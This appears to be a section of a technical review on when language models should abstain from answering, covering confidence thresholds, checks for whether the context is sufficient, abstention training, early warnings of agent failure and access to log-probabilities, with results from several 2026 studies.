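Confident errors limit how far a threshold on output confidence can reduce risk. Suppose 3% of all questions get a wrong answer that ranks among the most confident 30%. At 30% coverage, selective risk is 10%, and if those errors are spread evenly through the top of the ranking, a stricter threshold won't lower it. An operator needs another signal only if a 10% risk is too high. That signal has to separate right from wrong answers within the confident group, which is where probes and Sem-ASMI helped most.

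### Missing evidence and planted text

A high output probability doesn't show that the text contains the answer, so a system may need to check for that separately when deciding whether to abstain. Joren and colleagues built such a check in *Sufficient Context* and combined it with the model's confidence.

A language model reads the question and the context, without the reference answer, and labels the context sufficient or insufficient. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Because the sample is small, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87 and 96%. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched the human labels 81% of the time, but a deployed system has no reference answer.

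For the gate, the researchers used FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that is cheaper to run and had an accuracy of 88%. Most of its errors were insufficient contexts that it accepted as sufficient. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts and missed 4 of the 62 sufficient ones.

A logistic regression then combined the two signals:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 p + \beta_2 z)$$

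Here $z$ is 1 if FLAMe labels the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the model's own rating of its answer. For open models, $p$ came from self-verification, which used 20 sampled answers per question and five requests to judge correctness. This would have been expensive for commercial models, so they were prompted for their two most likely answers and the probability of each. The system abstained when the predicted chance of an error was too high. Insufficient context alone did not force it to abstain, because models answer many questions correctly without sufficient context.

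Adding the sufficiency label to the self-rating raised the share of returned answers that were correct by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemma answered only 18.4% correctly. The regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero there, so the combined gate was identical to the self-rating gate.

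Later work supports checking the text as well as the answer. Examples include Soudani and colleagues' correction for document support and Lavi and colleagues' direction for unanswerable questions. The size of the gain is less certain, because Joren and colleagues compared their method with self-rated confidence, not with token log-probabilities, and the gain might be smaller over a stronger baseline.

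The method would also need changes for long inputs. FLAMe has a short context window, so the software splits the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any chunk is. If each irrelevant chunk had an independent 1% chance of being labeled sufficient, the software would wrongly accept 4% of 6,000-token contexts (four chunks) and 47% of 100,000-token contexts (63 chunks). The rule can also fail when an answer depends on facts in different chunks. And if one chunk gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, each chunk looks sufficient by itself, but the whole context is insufficient by definition because it contradicts itself.

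Planted text is a harder problem, because a sufficient context may contain a false answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency this way, since a system can't know the true answer when it decides whether to answer. If someone replaces 4821 with 7350 throughout a document, the document is still sufficient, so the rater can't catch the false code. The operator has to restrict who can edit the documents, or compare important answers with an independent source.

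### Training a model to abstain

Instead of applying a confidence threshold to the answers, a developer can train the model to say "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this by replacing some answers in the training data with that phrase. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers than before, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Reinforcement learning has produced better results. TruthRL gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared it with an external threshold, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions without documents. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

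TruthRL had a lower average risk (26.9%) than the original model with a threshold on semantic entropy (31.3%), but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using the threshold. TruthRL's risk was lower because training had corrected more of the model's errors than it had introduced.

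Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and applied a threshold afterwards. The table shows average selective risk. Within each row, every system answers the same share of questions.

| Abstention training | Risk of the trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
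|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. The accuracy-trained model with a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which included two other versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. This advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 percentage points on the other two models.

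The external threshold is also easier to adjust, because changing it can produce any coverage from the same model. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 required retraining, and in eight of nine settings it changed coverage by less than five points.

These results support deciding outside the model when to abstain, but not with every output score. With a threshold on the mean log-probability, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. The models had reasoned before answering, which tends to make answer probabilities less informative. Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but on Llama 3.1 8B it also often substantially lowered the AUROC of mean log-probability, self-verification and semantic entropy. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore test the confidence score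 again.

A model can also use its own log-probabilities to learn when to abstain, without graded answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) had six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions and ranked the answers by mean log-probability. They then trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest-ranked answers and to give its own original answers to the rest.

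Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, and it answered 38% of all questions. Training with correctness labels reduced the error rate to 14.9% at similar coverage. On all six models, the difference between the two kinds of training was within the margin of error, though 700 test questions are too few to show that they are equally good. Asaria and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain threshold on the same log-probabilities. An operator who can read those probabilities may gain nothing from the training, but it could help when the end user can't see them.

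The trained model has the same weakness as the score. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the method trains it to repeat that answer. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received wrong answers that were too confident for the score to flag. This figure must come from a much more lenient threshold than the one used for the main results, where wrong answers made up only 2 to 7% of all questions. Confident errors are therefore far more common at high coverage, though they never disappear.

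### Whether models act on their own confidence

An external gate would be redundant if models already used their confidence well when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 short, four-option factual questions. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

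GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. The effect was about ten times that of question difficulty or of how easily a search could find relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, calibrated on separate questions, was 77%.

One experiment tested for a causal effect on abstention by adding a vector to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B while it ran, or subtracting the vector from them. The vector was the model's average hidden state on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, minus its average on 25 questions where that preference was weak. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 7.0% with the vector added, and 66.5% with it subtracted.

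The researchers attributed 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence between the real options and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence. This split is less informative than it looks because Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had a higher probability than any of the other four options. The measured shift in confidence is a change in that same difference, so it was bound to account for much of the change in abstention. The vector also came from a contrast that included the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states controls abstention. The prediction from the first round, which had no option to abstain, is better evidence that confidence in the answer matters, but it is a correlation.

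A model may also use its confidence poorly when deciding whether to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on this kind of question, and a simple calculation shows that an external threshold could do better.

Suppose the system returned the most confident 43.4% of the original answers, and let $w$ be the wrong answers among them, as a share of all questions. The right answers left out would make up $0.637 - (0.434 - w) = 0.203 + w$ of all questions. Every returned wrong answer outranks every one of those, and an AUROC of 0.90 allows only 10% of right-wrong pairs to be in the wrong order:

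$$w\,(0.203 + w) \leq 0.10 \times 0.637 \times 0.363 \approx 0.023$$

So, if the AUROC holds for the test questions, $w$ is at most 0.081 and at least 81% of the returned answers would be right. The prompt falsely warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option, which may have distorted its choices. Still, the gap between 69% and at least 81% suggests that GPT-4o's decisions left much of the information in its probabilities unused.

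Part of the reason may be that the decision to abstain also reflects a poorer signal, the confidence that the model states in words. In all four models analyzed, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers, but it still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for those probabilities.

As in Moon's tests, the models followed stated thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o was told to answer only if it was more than 46% confident, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to test 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

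### Detecting a failure and warning of it

Log-probabilities arrive with the answer, later than the internal signals, but the delay hardly matters when the input is long and the answer is short. In the *UT-ACA* experiments, on inputs averaging 252,000 tokens, the fastest fixed setting took about 96 seconds per run, and each output token took about 0.06 seconds. Waiting for a five-token code would add roughly a third of a second.

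Early signals could save more when the model writes thousands of tokens or works through dozens of steps, but only if they predict the failure before it starts. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested this on responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. They marked where each loop began and set each alarm's threshold to limit false alarms to at most 5% of healthy responses. The table covers the responses in which an alarm went off.

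| Model | First alarm before the loop: random alarms | First alarm before the loop: log-probability | First alarm before the loop: hidden-state probe | Median first alarm: log-probability | Median first alarm: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25% | 13% | 66% | 400 tokens after | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 10% | 59% | 945 tokens after | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 5% | 26% | 347 tokens after | 108 tokens after |

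The log-probability alarm goes off when confidence is high, because a model becomes very confident once it is repeating itself. It therefore detects a loop only after the loop has begun. Its AUROC over whole responses was 0.97 or higher on all three models, but this score does not reflect the delay. A rule that checked only whether the response had reached the length limit had an AUROC above 0.998, even though it could never give a warning.

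The probe gave real warnings on two models, but they didn't carry over well to kinds of prompts absent from its training data, where only 20% of its first alarms on Llama and 12% on Mistral came before the loop. Loops are also a very different failure from copying the wrong code. These results show why timing needs its own test, but they don't show that hidden states will warn of errors on long documents.

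*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer runs, in which AI agents searched the web to answer hard research questions. It tested five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of questions. Each agent had a context window of 128,000 tokens and could make up to 80 tool calls. At every step, the researchers recorded the agent's stated confidence and several measures of token probability.

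After the agent had finished, its stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures in a trained classifier did not help.

The likely reason is that agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of approach. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is a poor guide to whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. In coding tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and agents changed direction less often, stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point.

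Li and colleagues compared a method that makes the agent stop and reconsider during a run with one that lets it finish, then restarts if its final confidence is below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate on all three benchmarks with both models tested. For research tasks like these, a system should therefore wait until the agent has answered before acting on low confidence.

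None of these measures came from attention or the cache. Attention and cache signals are available early, but whether they predict wrong answers on long documents is largely untested.

### Reading more before abstaining

Low confidence can also be a reason to read more of the text and try again. *UT-ACA* does this while the model writes its answer. It stores the input's keys and values in blocks, and the model attends only to the most relevant blocks for each new token.

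1. The model proposes a token using a small number of blocks.
2. A trained detector estimates the probabilities that the token is correct, that it belongs to a reply such as "I don't know", and that it is made up.
3. If either of the last two probabilities is higher than the first, the software discards the token, retrieves more blocks and generates it again.
4. After accepting a token, the software reduces the number of blocks for the next one.

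The detector treats "I don't know" separately because a model can write that phrase with as much token confidence as a correct answer, so a single confidence scale could not distinguish the two.

The main test used 100 artificial biographies padded with Wikipedia text to between 171,000 and 400,000 tokens, more than Llama 3.1 8B can normally accept. The baseline was InfLLM, which always retrieves the same number of 16-token blocks.

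| Method | Average tokens attended | Accuracy | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfLLM, 8 blocks | 128 | 25.8% | 95.8 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 32 blocks | 123 | 45.2% | 98.4 s |
| InfLLM, 16 blocks | 256 | 51.2% | 97.5 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 48 blocks | 218 | 62.2% | 99.6 s |
| InfLLM, 32 blocks | 512 | 72.3% | 99.6 s |
| UT-ACA, up to 96 blocks | 498 | 74.6% | 103.0 s |

Reading more only when needed helped most when the average number of tokens was small. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. The benefit also depends on the task. On 8,000-token RULER questions, UT-ACA scored 14.4 with an average of 108 tokens, while InfLLM scored 24.3 with 256. With larger limits, both scored about 27, and UT-ACA used 31% fewer tokens.

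Output confidence contributed little to identifying reliable tokens. A threshold on the gap between the two highest token scores correctly classified only 55.5% of tokens as reliable or unreliable, compared with 83.4% for the full detector. Removing that gap from the detector's inputs lowered its accuracy only to 80.1%, so most of the information came from the hidden states.

UT-ACA never abstains. Once the model is using the maximum number of blocks, the software accepts the next token even if the detector flags it. If the biography doesn't contain the requested fact, more blocks can't supply it. UT-ACA could be extended to withhold the answer when the detector still flags it at the maximum. This would turn the retry into a test for missing evidence, but the paper doesn't evaluate it. The method also has nothing more to retrieve when the model already attends to the whole input. A second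 attempt should then use a shorter excerpt, which helped in Rodionov and colleagues' experiments.

### Access to log-probabilities

A gate based on log-probabilities also works only if the provider returns them. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. One developer reports in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that they had to give up log-probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

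Some later models do return log-probabilities. In another forum discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained them for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off, and one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In one user's survey, requesting two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors on every model except GPT-5.1, though another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. An operator needs these alternatives to compute entropy, first-token confidence or the gap between the top two tokens.

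OpenAI lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra, with no option to turn reasoning off. If log-probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, the model can't return them. An operator can check this with a single request. Even when a reasoning model does return log-probabilities, its reasoning may have made them less informative.

Without log-probabilities, the main options are to sample several answers or to ask the model how confident it is. Lacking log-probabilities would have mattered little in Li and colleagues' agent runs, where final stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 and the best measure of token probability averaged about 0.70. On short factual questions, however, Gabriel and Wang found stated confidence clearly worse than first-token confidence.

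Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, studied what a prompt alone can achieve. They report that token probabilities were unsupported for two of their three models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their prompt asks the model to state its confidence, gives it five principles about honesty and evidence, and announces a payoff of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays when

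$$p - (1-p) > 0.4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 0.7$$

The next table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA questions without documents. When the model abstained, the researchers made it guess to count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% |
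| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% |

A plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt here, and the operator can adjust it without changing the prompt. But on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, I-CALM did better than the threshold at matched coverage. Telling the model to say "I don't know" was the least predictable approach, with Gemini still answering 70% of the questions and Llama answering 0.2%.
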